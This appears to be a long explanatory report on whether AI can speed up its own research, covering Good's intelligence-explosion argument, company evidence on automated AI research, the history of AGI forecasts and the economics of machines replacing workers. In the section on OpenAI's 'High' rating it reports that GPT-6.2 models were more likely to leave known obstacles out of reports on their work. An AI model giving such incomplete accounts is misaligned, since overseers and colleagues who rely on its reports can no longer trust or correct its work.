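I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, considered in 1965 what would happen if machines took over that thinking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He then argued as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
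2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
3. Those machines would design better ones still, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good thought the explosion would follow unquestionably, and called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

Designing machines is mostly mental work, but finding out whether a design works often takes more than thought. A researcher with an idea for a better way to train AI models has to train one to see whether the idea works. A cleverer researcher would waste fewer experiments but would still need some.

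Good also compares his machine with individuals, but no one designs a modern chip or AI model alone. A machine could be cleverer than any engineer and still do worse than a company with thousands of them. Its owner could largely overcome this by running thousands of copies, if they worked well together.

In another respect, Good assumed more than he needed to. A machine that was bad at poetry could start the process if it was good at AI research, and one that was worse than people at research could still speed up their work. The process may therefore begin gradually, long before anyone has built an ultraintelligent machine.

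The prediction of an explosion is the weakest part of the argument, because even if every machine can design a better one, each improvement might be smaller than the last or take longer to find.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Suppose AI systems do all the research. Each time their ability doubles, research goes *y* times as fast. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes *d* times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, the doubling that comes *n* rounds later takes

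T × (d / y)^n

Each doubling takes less time than the last if *y* is larger than *d*, and more time if *d* is larger. In the two invented examples below, the first doubling takes 12 months and research goes twice as fast after every doubling (*y* = 2).

| | Next doubling 1.6 times as hard | Next doubling 2.5 times as hard |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 9.6 months | 15 months |
| Fifth doubling | 4.9 months | 29 months |
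| Tenth doubling | 1.6 months | 89 months |
| Time for all ten | 4.5 years | 33 years |

In the middle column, the doubling times shrink so fast that they never add up to more than five years, however many there are. Ability can't double infinitely many times in five years, so some physical limit would have to stop the process first. But the explosion Good described doesn't require infinite growth, and a thousandfold gain in four and a half years would be enough to qualify.

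In the right-hand column, machines keep improving for ever, but more and more slowly. After sixteen doublings, 138 years would have passed and machines would be 65,000 times as able as when they started. The next doubling would take about 35 years, which is how long people need to double their powers at 2% a year, so machines would no longer be improving faster than people.

Nobody knows the real values, but we can make a rough estimate for computer chips. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of components on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. There were about 21 doublings in between, so each took roughly 15% more researchers than the one before. It would be easy to keep up with an increase that small. But those researchers also had steadily better design software, so the true difficulty grew faster than this.

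AI software probably becomes harder to improve at a faster rate. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) estimated that doubling research effort yields about 1.2 doublings in the efficiency of AI software. In the terms used here, that makes *d* about 1.8, just low enough for the loop to speed up if *y* is 2. Their plausible range, from 0.4 to 3.6 doublings, puts *d* between 5.7 and 1.2, which includes both of the invented examples. They concluded that full automation of AI research would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, but that compressing more than ten was somewhat unlikely.

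### Waiting for experiments

The assumption that research goes twice as fast when ability doubles may be too optimistic. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, made one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This shortened total training time by only 1%, because most of that time went on other things.

Research has the same problem. Suppose that half the time in a project goes on thinking and programming, and the other half on waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and programming *k* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

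1 / (0.5 + 0.5/k)

Doubling the speed of thought makes the project 1.33 times as fast, and doubling it again makes it 1.6 times as fast. Even instantaneous thought would only double the pace. In the example that sped up, each doubling was 1.6 times as hard as the last. With this bottleneck, the first doubling makes research only 1.33 times as fast and the second adds even less, so the same loop now slows down from the start.

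However, experiments can also get faster. Better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of performance, so the same chips can run more tests each year. But ideas that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones, and only an expensive run will show which ones fail.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure the bottleneck using a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They found that extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power when they counted it in the ordinary way, but not when they counted it relative to the size of the leading models, on the assumption that useful experiments must grow with the models. The data therefore don't settle whether automated researchers would soon be short of computing power.

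Those researchers also need computers to think with. Vihan Jain, who leads work on recursive self-improvement at Google DeepMind, wrote in October that the loop speeds up when a team asks for an allowance of Argon, the company's new model, instead of chips. But a chip running Argon can't run an experiment at the same time. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $600,000 over a working year. A tenth of its researchers used at least $23,000 worth a day.

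OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. People can overstate what they would give up in a hypothetical trade, but the answers suggest that these researchers value the agents highly and could spare colleagues more easily than computing power.

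### How much of the research AI does

Nearly all the evidence comes from AI companies, which measure themselves and use different definitions. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

If Claude instantly did the 26% of the work that it leads, and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower because some of the work it leads may be work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR's estimate of the company's recent acceleration is too uncertain to confirm or contradict this.

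OpenAI said on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities and direct the work. They also intervened in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A system that needs this much help can still save researchers a lot of time, but it can't run a research programme on its own.

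When OpenAI's agents work alone, their success rate varies widely by task. In October, OpenAI put it at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring a run requires noticing when it goes wrong, but other people have already decided what to train and how.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, written in September, Naam judged that performance on OpenAI's research tasks was flat. OpenAI's October figures make that harder to maintain, because the success rate on tasks of two to four hours had doubled since March. His later calculation that the agents are reliable only on tasks of about fifteen minutes matters more for whether they can do research without people. Somebody has to check the work of an agent that fails half the time, and checking research can take nearly as long as doing it.

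Google DeepMind's October safety report on Argon describes a similar division of labour. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the report's main figures. AI writes more than 75% of the company's working code, but in September agents handled only 11.9% of proposed code changes from start to finish, up from 7.5% in April. People had to edit about 88% of the proposed changes, and a person reviews every change before release. People still do most of the work of choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training runs go wrong.

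The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied failed at similar parts of research. The outside study and the company's own report used quite different methods, so their agreement is reassuring. People therefore do a shrinking share of the work but still make the decisions that the rest depends on.

### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI rates its models for several dangerous abilities, including AI self-improvement. In July, none of its new models reached the "High" level for self-improvement, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High", and Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to the public. GPT-6.2 Sol, released with Astra, did not reach that level.

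In the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a model is "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, "Critical", requires fully automated AI research. One sign of that would be progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. A "High" rating therefore doesn't imply that the model could do research without the researcher.

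*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the five tests behind the rating. Astra had to find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, write faster code for one of the company's chips, improve an existing model within a fixed budget, and train models on data from machine-learning competitions. It also had to shorten the time it took to train a small language model to a set accuracy, which is the test most like Good's loop. thezvi calls the improvement on this test huge.

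Each test has a fixed goal and a result that is fairly easy to score. None requires the model to decide what is worth investigating, so a model could do very well on all five and still pick the wrong project.

According to the card, both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This bears on whether people can stop checking that work, because a research assistant that hides what went wrong can waste more time than it saves when other people build on the result.

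AI systems also help train their successors. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that other models had a significant role in supervising the training of the original GPT-6 Astra, released in September, which was a first for OpenAI. But OpenAI wrote the same month, in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today". Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead there.

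### Is the research getting faster?

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was beginning to move toward recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to create the next Gemini. But Google's safety report from about the same time found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, and rated the risk of such an acceleration as low for now.

DeepMind combined 92 tests into an index of Gemini's progress. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, so progress was about 30% faster. But the difference was not statistically significant, meaning that ordinary variation could have produced it. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more money and computing power. A 30% acceleration would matter a great deal if it lasted, but these figures don't rule out an effect from AI, because a few months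 of data can't distinguish an acceleration of that size from none.

Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, said on 30 November that self-improvement was behind the recent leap in its models. Google had released several models since Argon, so he may be right about those even if the October report was right about Argon. However, Mathur also reports that Google's parent company expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects this year. That much new equipment would make it difficult to tell how much of the leap came from AI's own research.

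Executives competing for customers and investors also have a reason to say that the loop has started, while companies writing safety reports have a reason to find that it hasn't, since a higher risk rating usually brings stricter precautions. OpenAI's "High" rating is more credible because it is awkward for a company to give that rating to a product it is launching.

DeepMind's report also relied on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, and people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers were doing on their own projects. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since, so the slowdown is probably weak evidence about today's agents. The programmers'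 misjudgment is a better reason for caution. People could also underestimate AI, because someone who expects little from it might not notice that it helps.

### Who would make the chips?

If an AI company automated all its research, its systems could improve their own software, perhaps a great deal, on the computers they already had. They would still depend on a long chain of mines, chemical works, chip factories, power stations and building sites for more computers.

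Robots in a factory of the Japanese company Fanuc have been building other robots since 2001, and can run unattended for weeks. But they repeat a process that people designed, using parts and materials that people deliver. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is among the most automated manufacturers but still employs more than 80,000 people.

AI can also help design chips. AlphaEvolve suggested a change to one of Google's own chips, and the company's engineers checked it and adopted it. But this kind of help doesn't include installing the machines in a new chip factory or repairing them when they break. Robots lag far behind people at unfamiliar physical work, so machines will probably depend on people for these jobs longer than for research. Without people to do this work, an automated laboratory could keep improving its software, but only on the chips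 it already had, which would gradually fail.

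## When have forecasters expected machines to surpass people, and how good were their forecasts?

The shortest timescale in Butler's machine chapters is ten thousand years, and his fictional author asks readers to imagine a hundred thousand. Since 1950, forecasters have mostly named dates within a lifetime. Some of those dates have passed, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened.

### Turing's undated forecast

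In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) proposed a machine that would learn from experience, with a teacher to guide it much as a child is taught. He thought that if this worked, machines would soon exceed our powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

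Butler's author expected machines to improve gradually over ages. Turing thought the first machine that could learn to think might be a long time coming, but that the rest would follow quickly. He didn't say how long either stage would take. He also predicted that intellectuals who feared for their jobs would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Number theorists have been doing similar work since Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

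Turing gave dates elsewhere, for different claims. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes his remark about machines superseding people: "If it comes at all it will almost certainly be within the next millennium." In a 1950 paper he predicted that by about 2000 a computer could imitate a person in typed conversation well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling them apart after five minutes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that questioners who chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5 for five minutes judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. On that evidence, the forecast came true about 25 years late. Turing also said on the radio in 1952 that it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred, which now looks too cautious.

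### Simon, Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote in *The Shape of Automation* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. He was generalising from programs that he and Allen Newell had written, which proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles by searching through possible steps. In 1985 no machine could clean a house or follow an ordinary conversation. Simon and Newell had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but this took forty years.

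Later forecasters relied more on the falling price of computation. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated how much computing the retina does and scaled this up to about 10^13 operations a second for the whole brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The first date was too cautious. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a machine of about that speed from 1,100 Apple desktop computers for $5.2 million, but it could not think. Moravec's figure for the brain is a hundredth of Carlsmith's central estimate, though it is just within Carlsmith's range.

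In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge forecast that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if such an intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He too relied mainly on the growth of computing power, but he allowed for other routes, such as links between brains and computers. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superhuman intelligence, though 2030 is still ahead. His claim about "means" is hard to score, because a machine built in 2029 might turn out to need only technology that already existed in 2023.

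Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, extrapolated the same trend in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by 2019. In 2020 a $10,000 chip could do about 10^14, so matching his figure for the brain would have cost roughly 2,000 times what he expected. His next two forecasts are not yet due. He expected machines to reach the human level in 2029, and he has bet $20,000 that by then a computer will pass a version of Turing's test with two-hour conversations. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he set 2045 for what he calls the Singularity. He expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was when he wrote.

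Moravec forecast hardware fairly well by counting operations, but this method could not predict when the software would be ready. Simon relied instead on programs that worked on problems people had already written out in symbols, and he underestimated how much human work does not come in that form.

By a demanding definition of human-level AI, every forecast whose date has passed has failed. These failures are weaker evidence against current forecasts than they seem, because until human-level AI arrives, every forecast that has come due will have failed, whether it is one year away or five hundred. The failures do show that clever people with direct knowledge of the field can be very confident and wrong.

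In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in such mistakes. They collected 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI and found that over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the forecast. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts and those in forecasts that had already failed. They also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no support for it.

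### Asking thousands of researchers

People who have no date in mind don't usually publish one, so such collections tend to leave them out. A survey avoids this problem. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a survey from 2012 and 2013 on when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer for a 50% chance was between 2040 and 2050. Only 170 of the 549 people they invited replied, and one of the four groups they approached was made up of people who had attended AGI conferences.

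AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs much larger surveys and has repeated almost the same questions since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could contact who had published at six leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI's dangers would be no more likely to reply than others. AI Impacts also paid respondents and tested the questions on people who explained aloud how they understood them.

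The surveys define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. They then estimate when HLMI will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

Some respondents estimate how many years it will take for HLMI to have a fixed probability, such as 50%, of being feasible. The others estimate the probability for fixed years. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. If half the respondents were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2040 and half were certain it would not, the average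 for 2040 would be 50%, although nobody had given that answer.

The two versions of the question should produce the same date, but in 2023 the 50% date was 17 years away for people who gave years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues combine the two. The table also includes results from a separate question about occupations.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks (HLMI) | 50% chance for all occupations |
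|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the last round only in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and 10% of recipients replied. These researchers answered before nearly all the progress described in this report, including Claude Opus 4.6, the humanoid half-marathons and both Millennium problems.

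The expected wait for AI fell by 27 years between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, from 45 years to 18. It would have stayed the same if people always expected AI in about twenty years. However, the wait is now within the range of 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found was common among forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

Butler forecast a wide gap between machines and people, so high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) might not fulfil his forecast. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within a given time after HLMI. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

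### Why "all occupations" comes decades after "all tasks"

Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every occupation, or would be close to it. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier, but in the 2023 forecasts it was 69 years later.

AI Impacts chose at random who would see which question, so differences between the respondents can't explain the gap. The definitions are also nearly the same, since both require unaided machines to be better and cheaper, and both make the exception for juries. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would not suffer a major disruption. And before people estimated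 a date for all occupations, they had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable.

That second difference may matter a great deal. People asked about "every task" may think of a typical task, but those who have just named the hardest job they can think of will answer with that job in mind, as they should, since "every" includes the hardest. Suppose there are 100 occupations and each has a 99% chance of being automatable by 2050. If the chances are independent, the chance that all 100 are automatable by then is 0.99^100, or 37%. With 500 occupations it is less than 1%. The chances are not actually independent, since one general advance could affect many jobs at once, but the last job will still take much longer to become automatable than the average one.

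In the latest round the two dates, 2042 and 2098, are still 56 years apart, so neither deserves much trust. Both have moved earlier in each round since 2022, and that trend is more informative than either date because the wording stayed almost the same.

### Forecasters with later information

More recent forecasts come from panels, forecasting websites and AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel about AI. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions, then measures their accuracy. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median chance of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey's well-known date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI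 by 2050 is about half of 80%, or 40%, so the chance must reach 50% later than 2050.

Anyone can submit and revise forecasts on Metaculus. The site's two main questions about AGI had about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters in July 2026.

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, in April 2025. The group now forecasts when AI will take over programming at the leading companies. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the previous forecast. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) made the group's dates slightly earlier again. It also explains that the original model used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would take over programming, so noise in METR's measurements also affects those dates.

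OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which means between 2030 and 2035 if "a few" is two to four. He did not define superintelligence. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, gave an earlier date for a broader ability, which Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* describes as his personal forecast, not the company's.

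At the other extreme, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) forecasts only how well AI will do office tasks. Experienced workers provided more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's answers to text-based tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to more than 70% in the summer of 2025. The forecast extends this trend.

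| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lin | AI is as good as the best human expert, or better, in almost every field | about the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | target of March 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing-style test, a reading test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
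| Mertens and colleagues | AI does most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard, 88–97% of the time | 2030, if trends persist |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and tests of knowledge and programming, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI is better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
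| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2098 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the different standards in the middle column. Kokotajlo, Metaculus and the institute's experts could all be correct, because a company might do without human programmers in 2028 while AI remains worse than good lawyers or therapists for another twenty years. The institute's standard also includes the word "every", so a single occupation in which AI lags could delay the date.

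Lin and the panel still disagree, however. Lin compares machines with the best expert in a field, a harder test than the top tenth of professionals, yet his date is more than twenty years earlier. His qualifier "almost every" explains some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain twenty years, so he and the panel must also expect very different rates of progress.

None of these definitions quite matches Butler's forecast. "Every task" is stricter, and several of the others leave out physical skill. Lin says that replacing physical labour on a large scale would require designing better robots and then building billions of them.

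### Too slow on tests, too fast on the rest

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. They expected the best score in June 2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts. The superforecasters' median date for AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute says recent results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

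The 2023 AI Impacts survey contains a similar error. Researchers gave 33 of its 39 specific tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. One of the few they expected to take longer was solving a problem like the Millennium problems, but AI systems helped to solve two of the Millennium problems within about three years. Mathematicians supplied much of the strategy in both cases, so the solutions might not show that AI could do the task alone. Even so, the researchers' forecast for this task was probably much too cautious.

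Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. For 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts first asked about in 2016, forecasters in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the original ones. Yet their dates for all tasks taken together moved earlier over the same period.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred. In its scenario, AI overtakes the best programmers early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February its authors judged progress to be about two-thirds as fast as they had expected, and moved their forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. At that pace, a scenario running from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would finish in the spring of 2029. The quarterly updates show that they have since moved their dates for automated programming earlier.

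The scenario's title also made its authors sound more certain than they were. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says that when they began writing, the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he thought AI had an even chance of having arrived. By the time they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median because AI can't arrive much earlier than next year but could arrive decades later.

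AI has progressed quickly at programming, but more slowly than Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. According to Observer, the head of Anthropic's coding product said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote just over 80% of the code merged there in May, which is below his forecast even at his own company.

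At Davos in January, Amodei said that the industry was six to twelve months away from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish. Eleven months later, the forecast looks wrong for at least one leading company, Google, where in September agents handled only 11.9% of proposed code changes from start to finish.

OpenAI has done better with one of its targets. In October 2025 Altman announced that the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and on 6 September OpenAI said it had one, based on its own definition and measurements.

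In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave the stronger version of AGI an even chance of arriving by 2031. By July 2026 that date had moved to October 2032, so the expected wait was still a little over six years. Sceptics complain about this pattern, which continued even as scores on nearly every benchmark in the earlier sections rose sharply. Part of the reason may be the model-car requirement, since physical skill has improved more slowly than mathematics.

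Forecasters underestimated how quickly machines would improve at tasks a computer can grade, and overestimated how quickly high scores would lead to machines that work without help. Both errors would follow from treating a benchmark as a fair sample of human work. Someone who thought the benchmark was as hard as a job would expect scores to rise slowly, and would then expect the job to be automated as soon as they were high.

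### Who forecasts, and why

People who run AI companies have a reason to name early dates, which help them raise money and hire staff. This can't explain every early date. Lin wants the companies to cut their research to about a quarter of its current pace, which would hardly help his employer in the short run. But an early date also helps people who want a slowdown, because a danger in 2027 is more urgent than one in 2050. Some sceptics have interests too. LeCun has founded a company to build the kind of AI he thinks will succeed where language models fail.

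Selection may explain early forecasts better than dishonesty does. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to take a job at an AI company, and people who think it is centuries away seldom write about it. We should expect early dates from AI companies and scenario writers even if everyone is sincere. Press coverage can also distort forecasts. ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* reported AI Impacts' 2047 date under a headline about the year when AI will take control, although the article explains that the survey doesn't predict this.

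Two of the selection biases in the AI Impacts surveys probably make the forecast dates too late. According to AI Impacts, people who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expect HLMI earlier than others do. Portfolio reports that the latest round probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. These researchers know most about unpublished models, but they also have the strongest incentives.

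Researchers already interested in superhuman machines may be keener to reply, which could bias the results in the opposite direction. They can't dominate the results, though, since only about 10% of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social impact of such machines. Grace and colleagues also warn that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no special skill at forecasting.

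Metaculus scores forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answers many questions that will be settled within a year or two, so both can help show who forecasts well over short periods. But a forecaster who is right about next year's benchmarks may have no special insight into 2050. When the institute checked its 2022 tournament, it found that the participants who had been most accurate about the first three years did not agree with one another about the long-term dangers of AI any more than the rest did.

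## If machines do everything better, what are people still needed for?

The earliest forecasts imply that machines will soon do nearly all office work better than people. Employers might still have a use for people in work where they have a comparative advantage, even if machines have an absolute advantage there. A producer has an absolute advantage if it makes more of something from the same resources, such as an hour of work, and a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other goods to make it. The economist David Ricardo used this distinction in 1817 to show that a country can gain by trading with another that is better at making everything. The same reasoning applies to a person and a machine.

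### A machine that is better at both jobs

Suppose that an office has two jobs to do, translating pages and checking invoices.

| | Pages translated in an hour | Invoices checked in an hour | Pages given up to check one invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The machine has an absolute advantage in both jobs. But it gives up five pages of translation for every invoice it checks, while the person gives up only a tenth of a page, so the person has a comparative advantage in invoices.

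If the person and the machine each work ten hours and split their time equally between the two tasks, they translate 505 pages and check 150 invoices. If instead the person checks invoices all day, the machine has to check only 50. This takes it two and a half hours, and in the rest of the day it translates 750 pages. The office checks the same number of invoices and translates 245 more pages.

Trade can make both sides better off. Suppose the machine's owner gives the person two pages for each of 50 invoices the person checks for the owner. The person then has 100 pages instead of 5, the owner has 650 instead of 500, and each has as many checked invoices as before. A machine ten times faster at both jobs would still produce five fewer pages for every invoice it checked, so the person would still have work.

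### When another machine costs $4 an hour

In this example the machine has only ten hours, so it has to stop translating to check invoices. If the owner can easily get a second machine, it can check the invoices while the first translates. The owner would then compare the cost of hiring the person with the cost of another machine.

Suppose a machine costs $4 an hour, including chips, electricity and repairs. It checks invoices twice as fast as a person, so replacing an hour of the person's work costs $2. An employer who pays $20 an hour can save $18 by switching. Contracts and habit may delay the switch, but an employer who makes it can undercut one who doesn't, just as Butler's owner with the better engine took his rival's trade. Eventually nobody will pay much more than $2 for an hour of a person's invoice checking, and if machines become half as expensive, the limit falls to $1. If the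 minimum wage were above that limit, employers would replace the worker instead of paying more.

In general,

highest wage = cost of a machine-hour × machine-hours needed to do one hour of the person's work

This is $4 × 0.5, or $2, for invoices and $4 × 0.01, or 4 cents, for translation, so the person should still check invoices. People can use comparative advantage to work out which job to do, but that job may not pay enough to live on.

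If machines are faster at every job, the second number in the formula is always below one, so nobody can earn as much per hour as a machine costs. Wages could still be high. If a robot plumber cost $100 an hour and worked slightly faster than a person, human plumbers could charge more than $90. A wage of $2 might also buy more than it does now, because machines would make many goods cheaper. But machines can't make more land, so rent might not fall with other prices.

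### Horses

The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in 1983 that human labour would lose its importance as horses had lost theirs when farmers bought tractors. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1900 and about 3 million in 1960. Comparative advantage didn't save them because, as the economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out in 2007, there was always some wage at which the horses could have stayed in work, but it no longer paid for their feed.

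Butler forecast in 1863 that people would end up in the position of horses and dogs. That prospect was more comfortable then, because the railways had increased the demand for horses, which hauled goods to and from the stations.

Unlike horses, people can own property, so a person who owns part of the machines can live on the profits no matter what human work is worth. This does little for people who own almost nothing, and the poorer half of American households hold only about 2.5% of the country's wealth. As long as votes decide tax policy, people can also vote to tax the machines' owners and share out the money.

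The need for customers may not stop companies from replacing workers, although some people argue that it will. Each company gains by cutting its own wage bill, even if all of them lose when everyone does it, and the owners of machines can sell to one another. So property and votes may protect people from the fate of horses, but they protect incomes much better than they protect jobs.

### Models of full automation

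In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) model what would happen to wages across a whole economy if machines gradually took over harder tasks. They rank tasks by how complex they are for a computer and simulate four cases.

| Scenario | Which tasks machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | More and more, but harder ones always remain | Rise roughly with output, at about 2% a year |
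| Baseline AGI | All of them within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All of them within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, then more slowly | Collapse, then recover and grow |

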